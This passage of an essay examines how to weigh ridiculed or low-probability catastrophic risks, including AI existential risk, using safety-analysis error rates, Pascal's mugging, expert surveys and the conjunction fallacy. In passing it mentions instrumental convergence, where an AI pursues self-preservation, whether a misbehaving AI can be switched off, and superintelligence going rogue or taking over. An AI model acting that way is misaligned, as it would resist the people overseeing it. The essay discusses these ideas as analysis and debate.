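A critic could answer Price by showing that a risk falls below even a very low bar. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, started running, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at an Oxford conference, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts. If that number is right, there is no need to spend money on further checks.

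Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number can mislead. A scientist who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that her argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the reader's estimate would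 barely change.

The chance of a flaw could be higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

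A report on an earlier American particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, relied on an analysis that put the risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, vastly larger than the risk the analysis was meant to rule out. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a serious flaw in the safety case. It didn't account for the fact that people would observe a long record of survival even in a universe where planets were often destroyed. They fixed the argument and got an even lower figure, below one in a trillion per year.

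The weak point in the method is the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. A bad argument for safety does not make an accelerator dangerous. In the example above, if the reader gave disaster a 1 in 10 chance once the argument had failed, her overall estimate would be about 1 in 10,000. If she gave it one in a billion, her overall estimate would be about the same as the report's. Someone who finds a black hole disaster ridiculous can therefore choose a very low number here, but she has to defend it without relying on the safety report.

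Independent arguments are a better way to lower the estimated risk. Mangano's analysis of the LHC, written with Steven Giddings, had three, and the case for safety fails only if all of them do. First, any black holes should evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, so if they were dangerous, the ones that cosmic rays produce would already have done harm. Third, even if that was wrong, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

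Ord and colleagues applied the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million, because there is a 10% chance that the right answer is one in a million.

People who laugh at a risk have usually not calculated anything. Their confidence rests on an impression, and impressions are surely wrong more often than published physics. To claim odds of a billion to one against it, they need better support than a physicist would, and they normally have much less.

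### Demons and simulations

These arguments could prove too much. Sandberg himself dismissed the risk from summoning demons without investigating it. Someone who dismisses the risk from machine intelligence could claim to be doing the same.

Sandberg answers that experts disagree about machine intelligence, and that the arguments for dismissing it are neither trivial nor undisputed. There is no comparable dispute about demons. His argument still allows quick dismissals. It takes little effort to check whether a danger has a plausible mechanism and whether informed people take it seriously, and demons fail both tests. Many people find both ideas silly, so that feeling can't be used to distinguish them.

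Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection, that their method might seem to forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can rule out that doing so will destroy the world. They reply that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Likewise, for all anyone knows, an institute of demonology would be as likely to summon a demon as to stop one, so r in the formula is about zero.

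Bostrom's simulation scenario is a harder test. In his 2002 ranking of sudden extinction risks, he placed the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that gets shut down third, above a badly programmed superintelligence. The argument is that future civilisations may have enough computing power to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors. If they do, almost all minds like ours could be simulated, and we should give some credence to being among them. Bostrom knew that listing this next to nuclear war might seem frivolous, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave it out until somebody had refuted the argument, because such judgments should rest on "reasons rather than untutored intuition".

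He is right that sounding like *The Matrix* doesn't refute the scenario. But the case for research depends on more than probability. Bostrom says that a shutdown might be a response to something humanity did or might have nothing to do with humanity, and nobody knows which actions would make it more or less likely. Even if the probability were 1%, a large research programme might not reduce it at all. One of Sandberg's forms of silliness is the thought that a message has no practical use. Here that is a fair reason not to spend much money, but it is not a reason to think the scenario less likely, and a few philosophers can examine the argument for little money.

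### Pascal's mugging

If the possible loss is large enough, p × r × L can exceed any cost even when p is tiny. Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people unless he is given five dollars. A few symbols can express a number far greater than the number of atoms in the known universe. The mugger can therefore make his threat enormously bigger by adding a few symbols. This hardly complicates his story and, on some formal theories of probability, doesn't make it much less likely.

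*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a version with easier numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal gives this a probability of one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

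Nearly everyone thinks Pascal made a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what it was. Yudkowsky admitted he had no satisfactory answer. He had noted elsewhere that people may be especially alert to absurdity when it could signal cheating. Someone who says he saw a little blue man in the street is just odd, but someone who wants your wallet so that a little blue man can bring you a pot of gold is probably a thief. If so, some of the hostility to strange warnings that come with a request for money is a sensible defence against fraud.

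One reply is that the mugger's story has nothing to do with the risks researchers study. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. Price makes the same reply about AI, where experts claim probabilities that are far from tiny. This answers most of the objection, but it works less well for a single researcher or donor, whose own chance of making the difference may be minute even if the risk is large.

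Another reply is that the possibilities cancel out, as with the pencil. The mugger might kill all those people *because* someone paid him. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post made this point, and *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) develops a related "many muggers" response that keeps standard decision theory. But the possibilities have to cancel almost perfectly. If people keep their word even slightly more often than they do the reverse, the huge stakes multiply that small difference, and paying the mugger still has the higher expected value.

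Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", under which the probability that one person controls the fate of many others falls in proportion to their number. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also rule out hypotheses probable enough to consider.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every way of handling tiny probabilities has an unwelcome consequence, including the simplest, which is to ignore those below some threshold. A theory may recommend, as Pascal did, giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better. If it doesn't, it must sometimes permit people to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that avoids both must deny that if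 one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

Sandberg's rule for apportioning effort is more modest because it depends on the future effort that checking could save, as well as on a claim's probability and importance. The mugger can exploit the importance term just as he exploits L in the formula. But nobody was going to spend years preparing for his threat, and no inquiry could settle whether he has magic powers, so checking his claim would save almost no effort later, while an asteroid survey can save a great deal.

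Checking also gets harder only slowly as risks get smaller. Sandberg reckoned that the work of properly analysing a risk grows with the logarithm of its improbability, so each further factor of a thousand adds about the same amount of work. A sensible inquiry can therefore begin with a quick check and stop if it finds no mechanism or nothing anyone could do. The problem returns when people include future generations in the loss. The number of people now alive limits L to about 8 billion deaths, but the number who might ever live has no obvious limit, and with a big enough future the case for studying a very improbable extinction risk starts to look like the mugger's offer.

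### Dismissal and familiarity among AI experts

If people dismiss AI risk because of its surface features, those who dismiss it should tend to know less about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, on how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and whether they agreed with common objections to it.

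Many of the experts knew little about those ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or knew only the name. Experts who knew it better were less likely to say that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Field found a similar pattern for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

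Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, and that cartoonish public versions of the danger, such as the Terminator, may be partly to blame. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who knew the terms and were much more worried than the others. Worry may also lead people to read about a subject. People who know a lot about demons are probably more likely than average to believe in them, but this isn't evidence that demons exist. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been the most willing to do so.

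He also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, including a measured one by Russell and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to show that the reading had any effect. Reading one short passage is a weak test of how real familiarity would affect opinions. Still, if people dismissed these risks mainly because they were unfamiliar, one might expect a clear explanation from a leading researcher to shift opinions more.

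Most of these experts did not regard the subject as silly. While 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, which is consistent with thinking a risk unlikely but worth studying. Their concern may be mild, however. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that most are not especially worried about an existential threat. Some of Field's sceptics also gave reasons for their views. One complained that a passage offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another thought that the current approach could not lead to general AI, which may be mistaken but is an objection to the technical argument rather than to the image of red-eyed robots.

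## The case for treating ridicule and fictional origins as evidence

Nobody has time to examine every warning. An engineer may hear in one month that phone masts, falling birth rates, a new pesticide and her own research could each end civilisation, and she has to choose which to look into before she knows which deserve it. She needs a quick test, and asking whether a warning sounds ridiculous is about the quickest there is. Sandberg objected that this silliness heuristic suits only familiar dangers. A sceptic can reply that the test only has to work better than chance.

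Suppose 1,000 alarming claims are in circulation and 10 are true, and that 90% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones sound ridiculous. If the engineer ignores everything that sounds ridiculous, she misses three real dangers but has only 106 claims left to check, of which 7 are true. At a week per claim, this cuts her work from about 19 years to two, and nearly 7% of the claims she checks are true instead of 1%.

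The same numbers give the right discount for ridicule. She threw out 894 claims, and 3 of them were true, or about 1 in 300. Sounding ridiculous therefore cuts a claim's probability to about a third of the original 1%. That may be a good reason to spend her time elsewhere, but it comes nowhere near justifying a probability of one in a million. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows exactly how often true warnings sound ridiculous.)

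### Krueger's list

In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger defends colleagues who have never looked into existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. He thinks the risk is worth considering, but that they may be right not to have considered it. Hearing an argument out takes time, and someone who hears out every claim with enormous stakes is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. The argument that AI could take over fails many tests that usually give the right answer, so its supporters can look like flat-earthers at first glance.

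Krueger lists eight such tests. Two concern the source of the worry, which seems to come only from outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and straight out of science fiction, whose writers choose premises to entertain. A third is the record of technology's critics, who have predicted doom from every invention while the world got better. The other five concern the claim itself. Nobody explains concretely how the disaster would happen, beyond a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The claim cannot be falsified. It is extreme, and reality tends to be duller. It conflicts with the experience of a researcher whose own systems are "dumb as doorknobs". The disaster is also too far off for anyone to foresee the specific problems.

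Krueger wrote the list in the voice of someone who knew little about the subject, and thought many of these reactions came from misunderstandings. The claim that only outsiders worry is false, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. Far fewer researchers would now call their systems dumb as doorknobs. A senior safety researcher complained that Krueger had deliberately made some items weak, which discouraged people from discussing the better versions.

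Another reader made a better argument about testability. He pointed out that research is much easier when frequent results show whether it is on the right track, and nobody can run experiments on extinction. He had stayed out of AI safety for years for this reason. But if people trusted only claims that someone had already verified, they would reject every warning about a new danger, because they have to decide whether to act before they can see the result.

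It is also fair to demand a concrete account of a risk, but failure to meet that demand is mainly a reason to doubt the particular account rather than the risk itself. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find it implausible that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would go rogue, and so mistakenly dismiss existential risk from ASI altogether. He thinks the more basic danger is the power ASI would give people, including the power to build other dangerous technologies.

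Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that six of Krueger's eight tests still made him distinctly more sceptical of AI risk, even though he knew the arguments. He left out the two about outsiders and science fiction. This is roughly the response to hope for from someone who has studied a subject. He no longer needs to guess how good the arguments are from who makes them or whether they resemble fiction, but a poor record of similar predictions, or a lack of tests, still gives him reason for doubt.

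Krueger thought researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect. He was less sure they owed the subject any attention if they had only seen a few headlines about Musk. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher's article in *New Scientist*, criticizes the profession more strongly. The researcher had assumed that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying, but after ten years in the field concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several rounds of hype had come to nothing, so researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and they dismissed outsiders' worries as science fiction without knowing the arguments. If that is right, an expert's laughter is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may come from the profession's habits rather than from assessing the risk.

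### "It is ridiculous" as an argument

The LessWrong post *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* tries to state the gut reaction as an argument people can examine. It suggests that people reach an extremely low credence in an AI catastrophe only through ridicule. In the post, Alice argues that the danger is real, and Bob is the sceptic.

Bob begins with no assumption in humanity's favour, since most possible arrangements of matter contain no people. He then considers that the total value of what people consume has grown for about 12,000 years, roughly following a power law, through a wide variety of disasters. Extinction would end this growth, so Bob takes the trend as strong evidence that extinction won't happen.

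The trend gives him less support than he thinks. The fitted curve has no values from 2047 onwards, as the post concedes in a footnote. One reader remarked that anyone who trusts the curve should therefore expect something unprecedented in less than 30 years. The curve also measures production rather than people, so it could continue even if machines replaced humanity. Bostrom pointed out that humanity would find a long record of survival behind it even if most such records ended badly.

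Bob can also compare humanity with other species, nearly all of which have died out, including every other human species. His defender in the comments replied that these comparisons would still leave humanity at least a thousand years, and perhaps a million. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, and that any estimate should start there. A low starting point is reasonable, but a credence of exactly zero could never change, because doubling odds of zero any number of times still gives zero.

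Bob next grants that Alice has very good technical arguments, and points out that very good arguments often turn out wrong. A participant in the discussion gave the example of Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* offers an example from AI itself. In the early 2000s some people argued for a "fast take-off", in which AI would race from modest to superhuman abilities. Their arguments had significant gaps, because they hadn't yet dealt with many possible counterarguments, and some people became more sympathetic to a slow take-off once others had published these. (The post does not claim that anyone has refuted fast take-offs.)

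The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to safety reports also works for warnings. Suppose catastrophe is 99% likely if Alice's argument is sound and 1% likely if it isn't. If Bob gives her a 20% chance of being right, his credence in catastrophe should be about 21%. If he gives her 5%, it should be about 6%. To get down to one in a million, he would have to be almost certain that she was wrong, and clever arguments don't fail that reliably. Bob's defender used similar reasoning on Yudkowsky's views and estimated the risk at about 60% by adding a 20% chance that Yudkowsky's account was right to a 40% chance that it was wrong but catastrophe happened for another reason. Clever arguments do fail, which is a strong reason to distrust a prediction of near-certain doom but a poor reason to feel sure of safety.

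Alice also has a motive to convince Bob. Doing so brings her status and perhaps donations even if the danger is unreal, and might help save her life if it is real. She would probably argue for the danger either way, so Bob learns very little from the fact that she does. He should even lower his credence if her argument seems weak to him and he believes it is the best anyone could make, since a real danger would probably have had a better case.

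Suspicion of motives is common in writing about AI. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes the field's long history of bold predictions partly to vague theoretical assumptions and partly to the worldviews and opportunism of the people involved. The post cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who suspected, as did *Nature*'s editors, that fear of AI helps AI companies attract investment. But people who build AI for a living also have a motive to dismiss the danger, because otherwise they would have to think of their work as harmful, so Bob has to discount what they tell him too.

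The post ends less sceptically than it begins, concluding that the arguments for existential risk are stronger than the argument from ridicule, or at least as strong.

### Ideas that spread because they are in fiction

The post's most interesting argument is that a fictional origin is evidence against an idea because of how ideas spread. An idea usually has to be sound or entertaining for many people to hear of it, and one that films and novels made famous did not need to be sound. So among the ideas we hear of, those from fiction should be true less often, even if novelists are no worse than anyone else at picking true ideas.

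Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about the future, of which 10% are true and, independently, 20% appear in fiction. Suppose also that we hear of an idea only if it is true or appears in fiction.

| | In fiction | Not in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | 80 |
| False | 180 | 720 (we never hear of these) |

We hear of 280 ideas, of which 100 (36%) are true. Of the 200 that appear in fiction, only 20 (10%) are true. Learning that an idea appears in fiction should therefore lower our credence in it from 36% to 10%. The odds fall to a fifth, from 5:9 to 1:9, because all the false ideas we hear of appear in fiction, but only one in five of the true ones does.

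Two independent properties can become evidence about each other once we know something that depends on both. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives a simpler case. Seeing a 6 on one die doesn't help us predict a second die, but if we also know that the two add up to 7, the second must show 1. Knowing that we have heard of an idea works like knowing the total. If the idea reached us through fiction, it doesn't need to be true to explain why we heard of it.

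The credence falls only to the base rate of 10%, the share of all 1,000 ideas that are true. In this model, then, an idea from fiction is exactly as likely to be true as one picked at random. Its fictional origin only cancels the increase in credence it received for being well known, so someone who never raised their credence for that reason has no reason to lower it.

The discount depends on how well dull falsehoods spread. If we also heard of half of the 720 false ideas that never appeared in fiction, 16% of the ideas we heard of would be true, and a fictional origin would lower our credence from 16% to 10%. Rumours and advertising spread plenty of dull falsehoods, so the real discount is probably smaller than in the first version.

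The base rate is a floor only because the model assumes that writers choose ideas without regard to truth. If they preferred far-fetched ideas, and only 5% of the ideas in fiction were true, a fictional origin would lower our credence to 5%. If they read scientific journals and 15% were true, our credence would fall no lower than 15%. The post calls science fiction a pretty good predictor of the future. A reader added that stories also influence what people try to build, with mixed results, since engineers made tablet computers but flying cars proved impractical.

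The discount disappears if an idea would have reached us without the films, because then the films don't explain why we heard of it. In 1959, 25 years before the first Terminator film, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. But stories about rebellious machines are even older, and it is hard to know how much attention researchers' warnings would have received without those stories.

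### When the source stops mattering

Several readers of the LessWrong post replied that Bob may have good reasons not to look into Alice's argument, but that once he has looked, he should either find a flaw or take the danger more seriously. *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the theory behind this reply.

Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener gives the geologist's claim a 90% probability and the boy's 10%, which is sensible if he knows nothing else. Then both present full technical cases, which are equally good, and the references check out. If the listener can follow the technical details, the geologist should now have at most a minor advantage.

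His explanation uses a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% probability to a slippery pavement. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and it makes no difference if she then learns that it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler "screens off" the night. In the same way, a true claim tends to have good arguments behind it, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's opinion is a clue to arguments that the listener hasn't seen. Once he has them all,

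P(true given argument and expert opinion) = P(true given argument)

An expert's ridicule is also an opinion, so the same reasoning applies to it. The argument about fictional origins needs one more step. Suppose that, among the 1,000 ideas, good arguments exist for 80 of the 100 true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones. As before, a fifth of each group appears in fiction. If we hear of the ideas that have a good argument or appear in fiction, we hear of 336, and 25% of them are true. Only 10% of the ideas from fiction are true, so a fictional origin is still a reason for doubt.

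Now suppose we examine the arguments. Of the ideas with good arguments, 47% are true, whether or not they appear in fiction. Of the ideas from fiction that have no good argument, about 2% are true, which is below the base rate only because the argument is missing. Fictional origin therefore matters a great deal until we have checked the arguments, after which it doesn't matter at all.

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. A horoscope that warns a woman about her brakes gives her no reason to think they are faulty, so she commits no fallacy by ignoring it. If a mechanic then finds that the brake pads have worn through, she would be foolish to keep driving on the grounds that the warning first came from a horoscope. A claim's origin can be good evidence about it when nobody has checked the claim. Relying on the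 origin becomes a fallacy when better evidence is available, or when the origin is treated as a disproof.

People can rarely check everything. Yudkowsky accepts that an expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions built up over thirty years. In a comment, he gave global warming as an example where most people would do better to choose whom to trust than to sift the evidence themselves. Another reader, writing 17 years after the essay, thought its advice had become dangerous. The reader argued that popular cranks often debate better than experts, that their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details, and that a single flaw a listener misses can ruin an argument.

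People also seldom give their whole argument. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that what they present is often a small fraction of what convinced them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found some evidence of this in *Why They Disagree*, where they used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast, many of them about AI. In 76% of cases, the argument depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Listeners can't check a premise they haven't heard, so they have to rely partly on what they think of the speaker.

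The study also found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, used as one premise that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, in effect answered him in a separate episode by arguing that an existential disaster allows no second chance. LeCun's premise is close to Krueger's test about the record of technology's critics. Because it is part of the argument, it remains relevant when the argument is examined.

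The source also matters when someone with a stake in the conclusion has chosen the arguments. If an estate agent lists five attractive features of a house and the buyer confirms all five, she has learned very little about whether the house is good, because almost any house has five attractive features. She needs to know whether the agent would have had more trouble finding five if the house were bad. The same problem arises with a campaigner's list of reasons to fear a technology and a company's list of reasons not to.

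In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 by 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), uses the scepticism of biosecurity experts to set a high standard for Ord's case, but still examines each of his arguments. He finds, for example, that Ord's evidence of accidental laboratory leaks supports a risk of pandemics like the 1918 flu, which nobody thinks would end civilisation.

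Thorstad's own arguments also need checking. He doubts Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics partly because he thinks replaying COVID-19 10,000 times would never produce an existential catastrophe. A reader objected that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19. This objection seems correct regardless of who made it.

### Risks that resist analysis

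Some arguments are too unclear for even a willing reader to check properly. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) noticed that people who study existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. For climate change, they have tested models, records of past temperatures and exact concepts such as sea level. For AI with the wrong goals, they had at the time only rough analogies, ambiguous words such as "intelligence", and systems that would probably be very different from the dangerous ones. Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative case for any major risk in his book.

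Garfinkel thought the worry might depend on ignorance, but that the people who worried could still be perfectly rational. He explains this with two slot machines. Each either always pays or never pays, and a gambler gives each a 10% chance of being the paying kind. She can pull the levers but can't see the payouts. The first machine has a model number, so she can phone the manufacturer to ask about it. The second has no markings. There is a 90% chance that the manufacturer will tell her the first machine never pays. If it does, her credence that the first machine pays will fall to nearly zero, while her credence in the second stays at 10%. She will then have much more hope for the second machine, purely because she couldn't find out anything about it.

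Applied to catastrophes, this reasoning puts the least understood risk at the top of a person's list of fears. Garfinkel accepted that better-informed people would probably look back and think this person had worried too much. But the person can't dismiss the risk yet, because there is a small chance that understanding it better would make them far more worried.

It may seem irrational to hold a credence of 10% while expecting it to fall. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains why it isn't. A credence should equal the average of the credences a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The gambler has a 90% chance of falling to zero and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, and the average is 10%. An inquiry that settles less follows the same rule. If it has a 90% chance of lowering her credence to 2% and a 10% chance of raising it to 82%,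 then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 1.8% + 8.2% = 10%

The expected change is zero, even though her credence will fall nine times out of ten. If she lowered it to 2% in advance because it will probably end up there, she would be ignoring the large rise in the tenth case.

The same thing happens when a forecast has a deadline. If a volcano has a 1% chance of erupting each year, the chance of an eruption within ten years is about 9.6%. After one quiet year the chance for the remaining nine is about 8.6%. A forecaster can predict this small fall with 99% confidence, and the 1% chance of a jump to 100% balances it exactly.

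This also affects how we should judge people who laugh at every warning. Lewis describes ten questions on which the accurate forecast is 90%, and a forecaster who says 99% each time. Nine turn out as she expected, and on those she looks better than the cautious majority who say 90%. But under a standard scoring rule in which lower is better, she scores 0.196 and they score 0.180, because the extra penalty for her one miss outweighs her gains on the other nine. Similarly, someone who gives 1% to ten dangers that each deserve 10% will usually look wise but is a worse forecaster than someone who says 10%.

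One commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* questioned Garfinkel's 10%, saying that many things could make him think "maybe that could be a huge threat", but that he would later dismiss about 99% of them. If his credence fell to 1% in those cases and rose to 100% in the rest, it should start at about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible candidates. Someone who first heard about overpopulation in the 1960s or 1970s, when many serious people feared it, might reasonably have given it 10%, whereas honeybee population collapse deserved less than 1%. Another reader thought 10% could be too low for AI, since any technology more powerful than humanity might deserve a starting credence near 50%. These different starting points may explain why estimates of AI risk vary so widely.

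Thorstad calls the pattern "regression to the inscrutable" and draws the opposite lesson from it. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, he agreed that if existential risk is high this century, it must come from sources that are hard to evaluate. But he saw no independent reason to think it is high. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war had all seemed capable of ending humanity, and each looked much less so once people examined the evidence. He thought these cases should also lower our credence in the risks that nobody can examine.

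Gibert compared this with an author who checks 49 of the 50 sentences in a text and finds no mistakes. If she knows the text contains a mistake, it must be in the last sentence. Otherwise, the 49 correct sentences are a good reason to expect the fiftieth to be correct too.

Garfinkel and Thorstad differ over whether learning about one risk should change our credence in another. The gambler's machines are unrelated, so the phone call about the first leaves the second at 10%. But the same people, using the same kind of intuition, thought up most of the existential risks on the list. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 20% of the dangers that alarm such people are real and that none are. Her credence in each danger starts at 10%. If five of them turn out to be unreal, her credence in a sixth that nobody can analyse should fall to about 5%. After ten it should be about 2%, and after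 about 24 it should be 1 in 1,000. On these assumptions, Thorstad is right that the murky risks should lose credence along with the clear ones, but the handful he names would only roughly halve the credence in each murky risk.

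## How much vivid detail distorts probability estimates

Garfinkel's gambler starts with a credence of 10%, and all her later conclusions depend on it. Few people have such a figure ready. They come up with one when asked, and it can depend on how much detail the question contains, whether the question lists separate cases, and whether they must answer with a percentage or odds. These effects have different causes and very different sizes, though people often attribute them all to vividness.

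### Linda, a die and an invasion of Poland

The best-known experiments on added detail are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one, students read about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her by probability. Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This breaks the conjunction rule, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Training made little difference, as 85% of 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory made the same mistake.

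Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each statement fitted Linda, a habit they called the representativeness heuristic. Her description doesn't fit a bank teller at all, but adding "feminist" makes it fit a bit. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. To test this, the researchers reworded the statement for 75 other students as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The blog post *Debating the conjunction fallacy* discusses another test, in which no student saw both statements. With 1 as the most probable, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4.

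Another possibility is that students don't use "probable" in its mathematical sense, so Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with money and without the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone would roll 20 times. Students chose a sequence and would win $25 if it came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, and at any given point in the run it is two-thirds as likely (about 0.5% against 0.8%). But it has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what the die would produce. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

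The experiment most like forecasting an existential risk took place at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Participants therefore gave the more specific forecast more than three times the probability.

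Other questions produced smaller gaps. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. In a separate study, 245 students gave an average estimate of 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

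As the LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion". But because the groups were separate, the result doesn't show which one was wrong. The group with the bare question may have guessed too low because its members hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland, or the story may have made the other group guess too high. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be *if* Russia invaded than how likely both events are, and that the first figure, which is higher, pulls up the second. Similarly, if people give a higher probability to a detailed AI catastrophe than to extinction from any cause, either estimate could be the mistaken one.

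### How common the error is

Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, and they warned that the results don't show how often people make such errors in general. Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. They told 147 students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When they asked other students how many men in a sample of 100 were in each group, only 25% made the error. When they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%.

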